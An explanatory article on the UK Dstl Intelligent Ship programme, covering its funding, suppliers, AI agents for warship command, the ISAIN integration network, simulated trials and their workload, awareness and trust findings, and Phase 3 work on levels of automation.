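# The Dstl Intelligent Ship programme on AI agents for naval command

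## Aims, funding and suppliers, 2019 to 2021

Intelligent Ship was a project of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. From 2019 to about 2024, Dstl used it to study how a small group of naval officers could share a warship's command decisions with several artificial intelligence (AI) tools. Companies and one university built the software, and experienced officers tested it ashore in simulated missions. The research budget of the ministry's Chief Scientific Adviser funded the project.

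Dstl found most of its suppliers through the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), a government body that runs funding competitions for early-stage ideas. In 2019–20 DASA assessed 1,172 proposals, backed 245 innovations with £42.8m and placed 55% of its contracts with start-ups and smaller firms. DASA's contracts are small by defence standards, partly by design. Rachel Solomons, a DASA delivery manager, told Naval Technology that firms new to defence often look for contracts worth much less than is usual in the sector.

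### How a warship makes decisions

A warship's crew commands it from two or three spaces. The officer of the watch steers the ship from the bridge and keeps it clear of other vessels. Warfare officers in the operations room build a picture of the aircraft, ships and submarines nearby and direct the weapons. The marine engineering officer manages propulsion, electrical power and damage repair from a machinery control space. The commanding officer sets the aims for all of these officers, and layers of supervisors and operators under them watch the sensors and pass information up. The armed forces call this command and control (C2), meaning the people, procedures and systems through which a commander understands a situation, decides and gives orders.

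*Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023), a summary Dstl wrote for later bidders, describes existing naval C2 teams as large and their communication as largely verbal and visual. A single manoeuvre can involve everyone. *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2* (Tate and Cooke, 2024), the project's closing paper, gives the example of a ship that must turn to bring a weapon to bear. The turn must follow the collision-avoidance rules, and it depends on the power and propulsion available at that moment. Three different groups of people hold the knowledge about the weapon, the collision rules, and the power and propulsion.

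A course of action is a plan or response that someone puts forward for decision. It may be as simple as a new course and speed. DASA's *Competition document* (2019) also lists choosing which drones or boats to send on a task, asking to change the rules of engagement, and having one ship track a target while another fires at it.

Dstl and DASA expected this way of working to come under strain for two reasons. Threats were becoming faster, more numerous and harder to detect, which left less time to make decisions. The volume of data was also growing, and because it arrived through "stove-piped" systems, each with its own feed, the command team had to absorb it, rank it and relay it to the next space themselves. DASA warned that the overload could cause confusion and late decisions, but it treated this as a premise and gave no figures for how often overload delays command teams today.

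### A clean sheet for the 2040s

DASA told bidders that the project would "start with a clean sheet" instead of taking the usual approach of improving existing systems one at a time. It argued that such upgrades tend to preserve the command structures, roles and skills for which the old systems were built. Its assessors judged proposals partly on how far they challenged current practice. Julia Tagg, Dstl's technical lead, described the same approach to Naval Technology as a "blank sheet of paper".

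That freedom was easier to justify because the 2019 competition was aimed at 2040 and beyond, and nobody had yet fixed the ships, crews or combat systems for that period. DASA's *Competition document* (2020), which set the rules for the second phase, kept the 2040s for the overall concept but also included the use of networks of humans and machines on military platforms from 2030. The two dates are compatible if the 2040s apply to a new kind of ship and the 2030s to individual tools, and DASA had hoped from the start to offer suitable tools to ships already in service.

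DASA did not make security, safety assurance or "reversionary modes" (the ways a crew keeps control when a system fails) a significant focus of the first competition. Proposals could identify problems in these areas, but DASA did not want them to constrain ideas at the outset. This was reasonable for early research, though it left much work to do between a successful demonstration and a tool that a navy could use at sea.

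DASA's press notice of January 2020, *Revolutionary Artificial Intelligence warship contracts announced*, called the warship "just the prototype demonstrator" for ideas that might equally suit aircraft or land vehicles. In *The UK’s Intelligent Ship project*, a 2022 paper by Dstl and two of its suppliers, Tate, Purvis and colleagues say the project used a ship because it packs several operating spaces, a large crew and many connected systems into one hull, so the problem is complex but has clear limits.

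Tate, Purvis and colleagues write that the project tried to find the best use of human and machine strengths together and "purposely did not focus on" cutting the crew. Dstl treated a smaller crew as a possible by-product and did not set out to demonstrate one. The 2019 competition did list shortages of money and manpower among the Royal Navy's constraints, and Tate and Cooke expected smaller crews to become possible once the technology had matured and was trusted.

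### Phase 1: nine small contracts

DASA launched the first competition on 19 June 2019 and closed it on 23 July, which gave bidders about five weeks. It had £1m to spend and expected to fund roughly ten proposals. Each bid had to come in below £100,000, for six months of work. DASA set six challenges:

- decision aids and mission planning for the command team;
- fusing information from all sources;
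- managing sensors and information, for example by sending a sensor to fill a gap;
- new interfaces between people and machines;
- teaming of humans and machines across the four areas above;
- integration of the parts into a more automated whole.

The teaming challenge came closest to the project's purpose. DASA asked how to divide tasks between human and machine, how to keep the human engaged and aware of what the machine is doing, and how to build trust. It also wanted AI whose conclusions a person could understand.

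On 14 January 2020 DASA announced that nine projects would share the £1m. The slides of Cox (2021), in *The UK’s Intelligent Ship Project*, a Dstl conference talk, identify them:

- Virtual Engine Room (VER), an energy system that adapts to the mission;
- The Cobotic Ops Room, on dialogue between humans and AI in the operations room;
- IBIS, on automating damage control strategy with deep learning;
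- FTEWA, on judging threats and assigning weapons across a whole force, with deep reinforcement learning;
- Optimising Interactions Between Humans & Intelligent Systems;
- Measuring Autonomy Team Effectiveness (MATE);
- Compounded Intelligent Agents for Optimisation (CIAO);
- Alternative Maritime Futures Prediction (AMFP);
- Artificial Intelligence Decision Aid (AiDA), a "virtual ship persona".

Only some of the Phase 1 projects have a traceable supplier. Shephard Media's *Dstl to fund AI in warship damage control research programme* names the damage control team as the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash with Decision Lab and Survivability. Decision Lab and the software firm Montvieux held the Phase 2 contracts that continued CIAO and AMFP, so they probably held the original contracts too. Cox also thanks Affect In, Daden, GE Power Conversion, Roke Manor Research and Thales among the main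 suppliers, but does not link any of them to a specific Phase 1 project.

DASA stated that all nine projects shared £1m, and bids were capped at £100,000, so Shephard Media's report that the damage control team had won a £1m contract cannot be right. The £1m itself looks like the money available rather than the amount awarded, because nine contracts below the cap add up to less than £900,000 (unless the two figures treat VAT differently). The "£4-million" in DASA's headline was the total for two phases, with £1m for Phase 1 and £3m to follow.

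### Work outside the competition

Alongside the nine contracts, Dstl commissioned the components that the rest of the programme would depend on. The most important was the Intelligent Ship AI Network (ISAIN), a software environment owned by the Ministry of Defence in which separate AI tools, human operators and a simulation could exchange data. The IT company CGI built it and delivered a first version in May 2020. Public ownership of ISAIN meant that Dstl did not depend on any one supplier's product, and in Phase 2 DASA required that the government retain the intellectual property in the infrastructure, information architecture and interface specifications.

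CGI also developed TacNav, short for tactical navigation. Software already existed for ordinary passage navigation, which means reaching a destination without hitting anything. A warship may also need to turn or slow down to launch and recover a boat or drone, reduce its detectable signature, or open up a firing arc. CGI had to add these manoeuvres to a tool that still complied with international safety rules. The work was due to run until July 2021, with interim versions for the other suppliers.

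A smaller task produced a proof of principle for predicting the "pattern of life" at sea, meaning the regular movements against which unusual behaviour stands out. It used a temporal convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to sequences, trained on data about ship tracks, the environment and socio-economic conditions. The Phase 1 AMFP project then continued this work.

BMT, a maritime engineering firm, carried out the study called Platform Design Risks and Opportunities (PeDRO). It examined the ship around the software and the supporting functions that the ministry calls lines of development, such as training and doctrine. Cooke and Tate report that its main lesson concerned the balance of investment. An AI tool may be able to decide that a valve should close or a pump should start, but the ship also needs machinery that can carry out the order. The cost, size, weight or power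 demand of that machinery may rule the idea out even where the AI works well. BMT also expected automation to become affordable at different speeds in different parts of the ship, depending partly on what commercial industry spends on the same components. This dependence on commercial spending is somewhat at odds with a clean-sheet design.

### Phase 2: one integrator and eight agent contracts

In Phase 2 Dstl set out to integrate the separate components. DASA offered £3m for 16-month contracts under two challenges, with bidding closing on 4 August 2020. One supplier, the integrator, could receive up to £1.5m to develop ISAIN further, connect the agents to it and run the evaluations. Agent builders could receive up to £250,000 each. The project usually used "agent" to mean a software tool that observes, predicts or recommends within one area of the ship's work. It used the term Agent for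 Decision Making (ADeM) for any group of agents, or of agents and people, that makes one decision together.

DASA wanted to know whether the agents in such a network could achieve more together than separately. The rules therefore required agent builders to attend shared scenario workshops, reach information-sharing agreements with the integrator and deliver software that was "ISAIN-ready". The integrator had to give Dstl an initial demonstration within nine months and the final one within 14. Newcomers could bid on the same terms as the Phase 1 suppliers.

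Naval Technology dates the awards to early November 2020. In January 2021 Defence Online (2021) reported that nine projects would share the £3m, but listed only eight organisations: CGI, Decision Lab, DIEM Analytics, Frazer-Nash, Montvieux, Nottingham Trent University, Rolls-Royce and SeeByte. The numbers differ because Montvieux had two projects, according to Cox's slides. CGI won the integrator's contract and so continued with the network it had built in Phase 1, as Defence Online reported that April. DIEM, Decision Lab and Thales supported CGI, according to Tate and colleagues.

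These sums are maximum contract values and announced totals. DASA publishes details of what it has funded, by financial year, in *Defence and Security Accelerator funding* (2017) and its later updates. Not every supplier can have received the maximum, because one contract at £1.5m and eight at £250,000 would have cost £3.5m, more than the announced total. If CGI received its full £1.5m, the other eight averaged £187,500 at most.

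### What the agents did

Cooke and Tate count ten agents developed in Phase 2. The eight agent contracts produced eight of them. The other two are TacNav, which CGI was already building under its own arrangement, and Blue Mirror, a reversed version of DIEM's Red Mirror. The table below has an eleventh row for SYCOIEA, a tool for judging threats and assigning weapons that Dstl brought in from its separate Above Water Systems programme.

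| Agent | Supplier | Task | Published technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNOT | Montvieux | Turns written naval orders into data that other agents can query, and back again | Purpose-built language model; knowledge graph |
| GALILEO | SeeByte | Breaks a mission's aims into tasks and allocates them | Goal-based decomposition |
| AFPO | Montvieux | Tests courses of action, watches events against the plan and proposes a new plan if they diverge | Neural network that predicts future positions |
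| ACE | Rolls-Royce | Manages power, propulsion and other marine systems | None given |
| TacNav | CGI | Plans safe navigation and naval manoeuvres | Optimisation agents |
| Red Mirror | DIEM Analytics | Predicts what an opponent will do next | None given |
| Blue Mirror | DIEM Analytics | Estimates how predictable the ship looks to an opponent | Red Mirror in reverse |
| CIAO | Decision Lab | Settles conflicts between the advice of different agents | Reinforcement learning |
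| HADES and IRIS | Sources differ (see below) | A method for designing human-machine teams, and a display that came out of it | Not applicable |
| IBIS | Frazer-Nash | Ranks repairs after damage and estimates recovery times | Reinforcement learning |
| SYCOIEA | CGI, HFE and DIEM Analytics | Judges which contacts are threats and recommends responses | Fuzzy logic and other AI techniques |

KNOT, the Knowledge-based Naval Orders Toolset, converted naval orders written by people for people into a form that AI agents could use. These orders follow a NATO message format, APP-11, which has fixed fields but also allows free text. Standard language-processing models performed poorly on that text because orders are not structured like ordinary sentences, so Montvieux developed and trained its own model. KNOT stored the result as a knowledge graph, a network of items and the relations between them.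 A hypothetical order to patrol an area until dawn would become a ship, an area and a time, with links that a planning agent could look up. When another agent changed the graph, for instance by recommending a course of action, KNOT could also write the change out as a formal order or status report for a person to read.

IBIS, whose name varies between sources, dealt with the "internal battle", the naval term for fighting fire and flood after a hit. The crew has to decide which systems to restore first, and currently relies on experience to do so. The right order depends on the captain's aim, since a ship under air attack needs different systems from one trying to withdraw. Frazer-Nash used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a reward or penalty for the result and gradually learns which actions work best. IBIS then ranked the possible repairs against the current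 command aim and estimated how long recovery would take. Its developers could also use it to explore what damage a given threat would do. Earlier Navy and Dstl work had relied on fixed rules, and the hope was that a learning system would generalise to damage those rules didn't cover.

The other agents had equally varied origins. Rolls-Royce had designed ACE, the Artificial Chief Engineer, to run the machinery of a fully autonomous vessel. For this project, it had to add screens and advice for a human engineer, with settings for low noise, economy or availability. GALILEO grew out of Neptune, an existing SeeByte autonomy product. Red Mirror's anti-submarine version assumed that a submarine had already detected the ship and was transiting, shadowing, attacking or retiring. It used the submarine's observed and maximum speeds to mark out where the submarine was likely to be.

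The only real disagreement between the sources over credit is about who supplied HADES. Cox lists it under Nottingham Trent University, while Cooke and Tate credit both HADES and IRIS to Frazer-Nash and Decision Lab. Cox is more likely to be right about the contract, because the university was one of the eight funded organisations and no other project is listed under its name. IRIS was the display for Frazer-Nash's IBIS and Decision Lab's CIAO, which would explain why Cooke and Tate's later summary names those two firms.

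Dstl bought agents through open competition, which covered a wide range of naval tasks for little money but made the set depend on what suppliers offered. Cooke and Tate acknowledge that nobody had designed the set to meet a particular military need and that most areas were only "1 deep", with a single agent. Navigation had more than one, so it was the only area where Dstl could compare rival agents' courses of action or arbitrate between them.

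## The Phase 2 system and its trials, 2021 to 2022

The Phase 2 suppliers had written their agents separately, in different programming languages and with different data formats. CGI therefore had to connect the agents through ISAIN before Dstl could test them as a team.

### How ISAIN connected the agents

Each supplier delivered its agent in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. CGI could then install the agent on Dstl's servers without rebuilding it. CGI assembled the network largely from free, open-source software. The network's core was Apache NiFi, a program that receives data, changes its format and sends it along routes set by engineers.

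Agents requested information from each other through ISAIN rather than directly. For example, TacNav might need a figure for the available propulsion power before it proposed a turn. It would send the request to ISAIN, which would pass it to an agent that could supply it, in this case ACE. Converters translated each message into the network's common format, which came from existing data standards for combat systems and radar, and then into the receiving agent's format. The answer came back the same way.

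Tate, Purvis and colleagues point out that this let Dstl replace one agent with another that did a similar job without changing the agents that relied on it. Phase 2 offered little chance to do so because most jobs had only one agent. ISAIN also included planning software that could work out which agents should receive a piece of data. However, Pennels, Brandon and Walker (2022) report in *ISAIN Admin Guide* that in Phase 2 this software handled only "system tracks", the simulated ships and aircraft around the vessel. Engineers presumably set up the other connections by hand.

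ISAIN could also hold an agent's output until an officer approved it. *ISAIN Developer Guide* (Froom, Pennels and Walker, 2022) describes a console on which officers could approve, reject or override an agent's proposals. In damage control, for example, the console could list a location, its condition ("no power") and an action from IBIS, such as resetting a fuse. Officers could also read the agent's justification and compare different agents' answers to the same task.

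CGI's engineers defined three settings for each output. With a human in the loop, the agent recommends and cannot proceed until a person decides. With a human on the loop, the agent decides but a person can veto the decision. With a human out of the loop, the agent needs no human involvement. The software did not fully match these definitions. Pennels and colleagues describe a time limit on each output, after which ISAIN confirmed or vetoed it automatically. Because of a software bug, the engineers set the limit to 15 minutes for outputs with a human in the loop, to give officers time to respond. An output that goes ahead after 15 minutes without a response is closer to having a human on the loop.

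### An order passing through the system

Dstl and CGI grouped the agents and officers by the decisions they had to make together. The table gives the groupings that Tate, Purvis and colleagues published.

| Stage | Agents | Officers | Shared task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planning | KNOT, GALILEO, AFPO, ACE, TacNav | Commanding officer | Plan the route from the mission and its constraints |
| Transit | TacNav, AFPO, ACE, IRIS, SYCOIEA | Officer of the watch | Monitor the route and update it |
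| External battle, including air defence | SYCOIEA, TacNav, Red Mirror | Air warfare officer, principal warfare officer | Predict and assess threats and choose a response |
| Damage control | SYCOIEA, TacNav, ACE, IBIS | Principal warfare officer, marine engineering officer | Assess the ship's condition and choose what to do about it |

If the commanding officer received a written order to enter a contested strait and gather information, KNOT would turn the order into data, GALILEO would divide it into tasks, and TacNav would plan a route within the limits that ACE set for power and propulsion. AFPO would test the plan against the likely movements of other vessels before the commanding officer finalised it. If SYCOIEA assessed a contact as a threat during the transit, that could prompt a request to TacNav for a new course, with the officer of the watch supervising.

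If aircraft then attacked, TacNav would have to find a heading that gave the ship's weapons a clear line of fire, while Red Mirror predicted the attackers' next move for the two warfare officers. After a hit, IBIS would estimate what the crew could restore and how soon, and the other agents would have to plan within those limits. In the project's closing paper, Tate and Cooke cite this use of IBIS as an example of a link that emerged once the agents and their developers worked together.

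Cooke and Tate list gaps in the network in their 2023 summary. No agent managed the mission as a whole, so the agents had no single source for its current priorities. Some had to infer them from the command aim or the state of the damage. The simulation also lacked a platform management system, the software that monitors and controls a ship's power, cooling and other services. ACE simulated enough of one for its own needs, but several other agents would have benefited from the same information.

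### Command Lab and the blockade scenario

Dstl held four evaluation events in Command Lab, its simulation facility at Portsdown West in Hampshire. The lab could seat up to 12 operators and reproduce displays from the Royal Navy's Type 23 and Type 26 frigates. Three of the events were interim evaluations. The fourth, which Cox said was planned for February 2022, combined the final evaluation with a demonstration for stakeholders.

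The schedule was tight, partly because of Covid restrictions. Within about two weeks, the suppliers had to finish connecting their agents, fix faults and train the officers, and then run two or three days of evaluation. Command Lab was still under development, which forced further changes to the plan.

Dstl's Military Advisors, experienced officers attached to the laboratory, played five roles: commanding officer, air warfare officer, principal warfare officer, officer of the watch and marine engineering officer. Each used one to three agents suited to the role.

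In the scenario, the English Channel represented a strait vital to trade, because Dstl had good data and models for it. A hostile force held the land on both sides, and its ships and aircraft harassed, boarded or turned away some merchant vessels. A British carrier group had orders to break the blockade, and the Intelligent Ship went ahead of it to gather information. The mission began with planning the entry, continued through a transit with a submarine encounter and probes by the opponent, and ended with air defence and damage control.

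Dstl wrote the scenario so that every agent and connection would be used, and avoided the ministry's accredited scenarios because of their classification. The scenario suited a test of integration, but it is weak evidence of how often the agents would be useful on an ordinary deployment. After the second event, Dstl stopped running whole phases of the mission, which had proved inefficient. The last two events used vignettes of about 30 minutes, which the team could repeat or restart after a fault.

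### What the final event compared and measured

Dstl chose not to compare the new system with today's operations room because officers have long practice with current equipment, whereas some of the agents had been in development for less than two years. A future ship might also need different roles and people with different skills. These were good reasons, but without that comparison the trials cannot show whether five officers with AI agents would perform better or worse than an existing command team.

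The final event instead compared two ways of using the same agents. In the stand-alone arrangement, each officer used the agents as separate aids and controlled what information passed between them. In the networked arrangement, the agents exchanged information directly and also gave their results to the officers. Dstl treated the agents as taking the place of the supervisors and operators who now work under those officers.

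The arrangements also differed in how much control officers had over the information. According to Pennels and colleagues, ISAIN's stand-alone mode placed the approval console between the agents, and its networked mode removed the approval step. The console then showed officers what the agents had exchanged, but they could not veto it. If the final event used the software as the guide describes, a change in workload or trust could have come from the faster flow of information or from the officers' loss of control over it.

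The officers filled in questionnaires after each vignette. They rated their workload on the Task Load Index (TLX), which dates to work by NASA researcher Sandra Hart in the 1980s. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. NASA combines them into a weighted average, but Dstl reported effects on individual scales.

For situational awareness the officers used 3D-SART, a short form of the Situation Awareness Rating Technique. It asks how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention the person could supply and how well the person understood events. The usual formula is:

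awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

The score can therefore fall because an officer paid less attention, even if their understanding was unchanged. In its two accounts, Dstl does not say which part of the score changed. Any self-rating of awareness is also limited because people cannot report what they have failed to notice. *Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART)*, a description of the method, quotes the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's view that such ratings mostly reflect people's confidence in their awareness.

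The trust questionnaire, which M. Körber published in 2018, has 19 statements in six groups. Some, such as "I can rely on the system", concern the system the officer is using. Others, such as "Automated systems generally work well", measure propensity to trust, which is a person's general attitude to automation.

Dstl's team then used analysis of variance to test whether networking and the officers' different roles affected the ratings. This statistical method compares the differences between conditions with the variation within them. Where the team found an effect, it checked whether the ratings had improved or worsened. It also studied event logs, screen captures and video.

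### Lower workload, awareness and trust

Tate, Purvis and colleagues found that networking the agents appeared to reduce time pressure and perhaps mental demand, mainly in air defence and damage control. This is plausible because officers have the least time to transfer information between screens during those parts of the mission.

In the planning, transit and probe events, the officers had lower situational awareness with networking. Cooke and Tate suggest that officers may lose awareness when they have an agent work up a plan, but they say the order of the runs or the details of those events could have caused the fall.

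Trust fell too, although the two accounts describe the result differently. Tate, Purvis and colleagues report lower trust in the system, while Cooke and Tate report a lower propensity to trust, a general attitude to automation that a half-hour vignette should do little to change. The officers may have generalised from a frustrating session, or the result may be noise.

The officers generally spoke less when the agents were networked, though the amount varied between vignettes. The agents may have taken over routine reports. But speech also lets the rest of a command team hear what is happening, so speaking less could have contributed to the loss of awareness, a link Dstl did not test.

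In the first two events, officers had also used voice to check that the machines were acting, because many automated processes gave little confirmation that a task was under way. CGI built monitoring dashboards, but the servers lacked the capacity to run them alongside the agents in the final event. Dstl warned the officers of this beforehand and demonstrated the dashboards afterwards. Tate and Cooke later reported that trust and awareness were affected when officers could not tell whether an agent had no course of action to offer or was still calculating. Some of the lost trust may therefore have come from missing status messages, which designers can add without giving up the network.

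Differences between the agents also affected the ratings. Frustration ranged from low to very high, and ratings for all six groups of trust statements varied between agents. Some screens, such as ACE's, were additions to existing software, and visual style differed between suppliers. IRIS, one of the more integrated displays, arrived too late for much testing. Because the officers never swapped roles, Dstl could not separate the effect of an agent from the habits and experience of the person using it.

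The statistics only weakly support any of these effects. Dstl conducted five runs across four combinations of conditions (two sets of mission events, each with the agents networked or not), so the comparison could not be evenly balanced. If one officer filled each role throughout, all the ratings came from five people. The questionnaires produced at least 13 outcomes: six for workload, one for awareness and six for trust. If these outcomes were independent and Dstl tested each at the usual 5% threshold, there would be nearly an even chance of at least one false positive. Dstl published no averages or significance values, and Cooke and Tate call the results only "indicative".

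The order of the runs could also have biased the comparison, because the officers had little training on the agents and probably improved with practice. The published accounts conflict about the order. Cooke and Tate put the stand-alone runs first in one passage and the networked runs first in another. Tate, Purvis and colleagues also put the networked runs first.

- If the networked runs came first, the officers were least practised when they did them. Networking may then have looked worse for awareness and trust than it really was, and the drop in time pressure is more impressive because practice did not help it.
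- If the stand-alone runs came first, practice could explain the lower workload in the networked runs. The falls in awareness and trust would be more worrying, because they happened despite the extra practice.

Tiredness would have the opposite effect to practice in both cases. A larger trial could control for order by having half its teams start with one arrangement and half with the other.

Conditions were also easier than at sea because the agents worked only with clean, simulated data. The officers were experienced and understood new technology well, but may have been less at ease with digital tools than younger crews, so they were not typical users. The questionnaires recorded how the officers felt about the work, but did not measure whether networking led to faster or better decisions, which was the purpose of the concept.

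The trials gave much firmer evidence that the integration worked, since a working demonstration is enough to show this even with few participants. Agents from several companies, at different levels of maturity, exchanged data with one another and with officers across a complete simulated mission.

### Predicting the ship's course

In the test of the ship's predictability, Blue Mirror tried to forecast changes of course using only what an opponent could observe. Tate, Purvis and colleagues report that its forecasts were right 50% to 90% of the time, depending on the width of the sector in which it had to place the new course, from 10 to 40 degrees. Accuracy was presumably lower for narrower sectors.

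A random guess would be right about 3% of the time with 10-degree sectors and about 11% of the time with 40-degree sectors. Real ships do not turn at random, so Dstl used stronger baselines, such as assuming that the ship would do whatever it had done most often before. Blue Mirror beat these baselines, but Dstl did not publish their scores, so the size of its advantage is unknown.

Cooke and Tate caution that high predictability is to be expected. The international collision rules exist partly so that ships can anticipate one another, and TacNav followed them. In combat a commander might ignore the rules or deliberately act against expectation, which the test did not cover. Dstl reported no equivalent figure for a ship under human control, so the result does not show that AI made the ship easier to predict. Blue Mirror's designers also had an advantage over a real opponent, because the founder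 of DIEM Analytics, which built Blue Mirror, had led work on key modules of TacNav.

### What Dstl recommended

Cooke and Tate recommended further trials to confirm whether networking changes workload, awareness and trust. They wanted these trials to measure what the system achieves and to follow a strict protocol, because debugging and demonstrations had competed with data gathering in Phase 2. They also proposed putting the system under more strain, with large numbers of threats, deliberate failures of key components and more realistic data.

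Cooke and Tate also recommended common standards for data, messages and screens, because the suppliers had used different conventions even for time, heading and position. They wanted status messages that adapt to the pace of events and to how far the officers trust the system, and said work should begin on security and on verification and validation, the checks that software meets its specification and its users' needs.

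The most far-reaching proposal was to cover a smaller area of naval work with fewer agents. In Phase 2 the set of agents had largely determined what each officer did, and the roles copied those on current ships. Concentrating on one area would let Dstl design the officers' roles, number and screens around the task. DASA's *The Intelligent Ship* (2023), the call for Phase 3 bids, likewise criticises the earlier phases for adding human operators on top of the system through separate interfaces instead of designing them into it from the start.

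## Phase 3 and the question of who decides, 2023 to 2024

To design people into the system from the start, Dstl had to settle which decisions to give them, and its answer changed over four years. In the 2020 call for Phase 2, DASA described AI and people as "equal not subservient" when making joint decisions. A team might be all AI agents, all people or a mix, and a person and an agent might be able to fill the same role. DASA also wanted to show several AI tools making collective decisions "both with and without human operator judgement".

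In the trials, Tate, Purvis and colleagues used "equal" for the networked arrangement and "subservient" for the stand-alone one. "Equal" described how information moved and did not mean that an agent could overrule an officer. One agent, ACE, did act on its own authority, however. Mansor's 2022 Rolls-Royce paper, *Human-machine teaming for Artificial Chief Engineer*, explains that in the networked trials ACE always changed the settings of the simulated machinery itself and then displayed what it had done.

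By April 2023 Cooke and Tate accepted that any complex C2 system with a lot of AI would probably still include people, particularly for analysis and decisions. In the Phase 3 call, DASA asked bidders to specify in their designs how many operators there would be, what roles they would have and what information they would need. Bidders did not have to copy the ranks, skills or procedures of existing operations rooms.

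In their 2024 closing paper, Tate and Cooke state that the project aimed to improve military decisions, not to pursue full autonomy for its own sake. They favour keeping people involved because automation will continue to have limits and UK policy requires it, though they expect machines to take some decisions alone. They also warn that manual control after a failure may one day be impossible on some ships, because the systems are too complex, the fallback costs too much or nobody is aboard.

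### The Phase 3 contract

DASA offered up to £1.7m, excluding VAT, to a single team for at most 16 months of work. Companies could not bid alone. Bidding closed on 6 June 2023, and Naval News' *UK looks to explore human-autonomy teams for naval C2* reported that DASA planned to award the contract in the third quarter of that year. DASA suggested air defence as the test case because of the demands it expected from the Royal Navy's planned Future Air Dominance System.

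CGI led the work, according to Tate and Cooke, and Decision Lab and DIEM Analytics developed its framework for decisions. The rest of the team is hard to establish because Tate and Cooke thank 19 organisations without separating those that worked on Phase 3 from those that worked only on earlier phases. No award notice with the final value has been found.

The narrower scope was a response to Phase 2. At a supplier event in March 2023, someone asked whether the earlier phases had reached no strong conclusion because the work "was a mess". DASA's *Intelligent Ship Phase 3* (2023), a record of the questions, gives the reply that much had been "designed by accident and opportunity". DASA changed this to "competition and opportunity" in the later competition document.

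DASA wanted the new team to reuse the Phase 2 agents where possible and to spend little on new ones. After an initial design period and a review with Dstl, the team would build the system and test it with operators in a series of short evaluations. The scenario had to be hard enough to make the agents disagree and include changes in tempo, threat and how much the humans did. If the trials needed approval from the ministry's research ethics committee, that could take up to six of the 16 months.

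The designers began with the functions that air defence requires and derived a team from them. Tate and Cooke contrast this with the usual way of introducing AI, where an agent takes over one person's job, such as compiling the picture of nearby aircraft, and the other jobs stay much the same. A broader agent may change which skills the navy needs and how junior officers gain experience, which would affect recruitment and training.

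Tate and Cooke report design insights from this work but no performance figures. Phase 3 was due to finish in January 2025, after the closing paper, so its last evaluations may have come too late to include. Neither Dstl nor the three known suppliers appear to have published any figures since, so it is unknown whether a team designed around its human members did better than the Phase 2 arrangement.

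### Matching the decision to the level of automation

The level of automation is how far people leave a task to the machine. Engineers have no agreed scale for it. Mansor cites one scheme with ten levels and another with six. Decision Lab and DIEM used three categories:

- **Decision support:** agents supply information and options, and a person decides.
- **Augmenting:** people and agents share the work of reaching the decision.
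- **Fully automated:** the machine decides and acts.

The short definitions here are based on the plain meaning of the labels, since Tate and Cooke say only that each category blends human and machine work differently. The category depends on the decision, including how much time is available, how much is at risk and how complex the problem is. In Phase 2, engineers had instead set the human's role separately for each agent's output.

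Two invented cases show how the framework might apply. In the first, a generator trips during a quiet passage and the ship needs another one running within seconds. The problem is simple, and starting the wrong generator would waste some fuel but do little lasting harm. This decision suits full automation, with ACE starting the replacement and informing the marine engineering officer.

In the second, an aircraft ten minutes away has left its expected route and does not answer the radio. It could be an attacker or an airliner with a fault. A mistake could kill everyone aboard, and the officers have time to try other radio channels, check flight plans and send a warning. This case suits decision support, in which SYCOIEA could assess the threat and suggest responses, but the officers would decide whether to fire.

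The project worked through a complex air-defence scenario to find "hot spots", the moments when the speed or complexity of a decision strains the system and its operators. A missile 30 seconds away would be an obvious example. The short time favours automation, while the risk of hitting the wrong target favours a human decision. Tate and Cooke publish no rule for weighing one against the other. An officer could decide earlier, for example by authorising automatic fire only against very fast, low-flying objects in a given sector. The machine would then act alone in the last seconds, within limits the officer set when there was time to think.

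### Changing who decides during a mission

The right level of automation may change within minutes. DASA proposed in 2020 that work should shift between people and AI as the situation changed, and Tate and Cooke suggest workload, threat and trust as reasons for a shift. They also want officers to take manual control at times in peacetime, to keep their skills and learn where the automation fails.

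Each shift creates a risk that nobody is making the decision. An officer may assume that an agent is still handling a threat after the agent has returned the task, or may override an agent without realising that it has already acted. Tate and Cooke compare this to driver-assistance systems in cars, where drivers need to know what they are responsible for and watch the road closely enough to take over. They call for a clear policy on how levels change, and for the level and the officer's role to be visible at all times.

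Rolls-Royce's tests of ACE suggest that a visible label would not be enough. Mansor describes three modes that resemble CGI's settings for agents' outputs. ACE either acts and informs the user, waits a set period for a veto, or waits for approval. The screen was almost the same in all three, apart from added buttons.

Users found ACE's decisions mostly logical when it acted alone, and they thought the screen gave them useful information. When they had to veto or approve decisions, they said the screen showed too little to decide on and was hard to interpret quickly. Mansor suggests that people may examine a proposal more closely when they hold the final authority. This is an early finding, because the sample was too small for statistical tests and the veto and approval modes never ran in the networked trials. It still matters for the design of a handover, because moving a decision from the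 machine to an officer means the officer needs more explanation, often when there is least time to read it.

Long quiet periods pose the opposite problem. Mansor points out that people perform worse when they have little to do except watch, an effect her short test sessions could not show. An officer who has supervised a reliable agent for six hours may be slow to take over from it, even with a good display. This adds to the concern from Phase 2, where officers reported lower awareness in some events when the agents were networked.

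Tate and Cooke recommend training the officers and agents together, so that officers learn the agents' limits and the agents can learn from the officers' responses. Real experience is scarce because warships rarely face serious attacks, so an agent may be "inexperienced" in the situations where it would have the most authority. Sharing data across a fleet or with allies could help, but simulation would have to supply much of the remaining experience.

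### Arbitrating between agents

The system may have to resolve conflicts between recommendations before anyone can accept one. The project called this arbitration and required that the result be explainable. Tate and Cooke give the example of a ship turning to bring a weapon to bear. Such a turn can involve a conflict because TacNav's safe course may differ from the heading the air-defence agent needs, and ACE's power limit restricts both.

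The table works through such a conflict with invented scores out of ten. A third option is a compromise between the two headings.

| Option | Safe navigation | Line of fire | Total with equal weights | Total with line of fire counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TacNav's course | 9 | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| Air-defence heading | 4 | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| Compromise | 7 | 7 | 14 | 21 |

With equal weights, the compromise wins. If the arbitrator gives the line of fire double weight, the air-defence heading wins, although nothing outside the ship has changed. ACE's limit can also change the result. Mansor describes the simulated ship as an 8,000-tonne destroyer with a top speed of 26 knots and a cruising speed of 18, driven by either a gas turbine or two electric motors. If the compromise required 24 knots and the turbine had failed, the motors probably could not provide that speed. The compromise would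 then be ruled out, and the air-defence heading would win even with equal weights.

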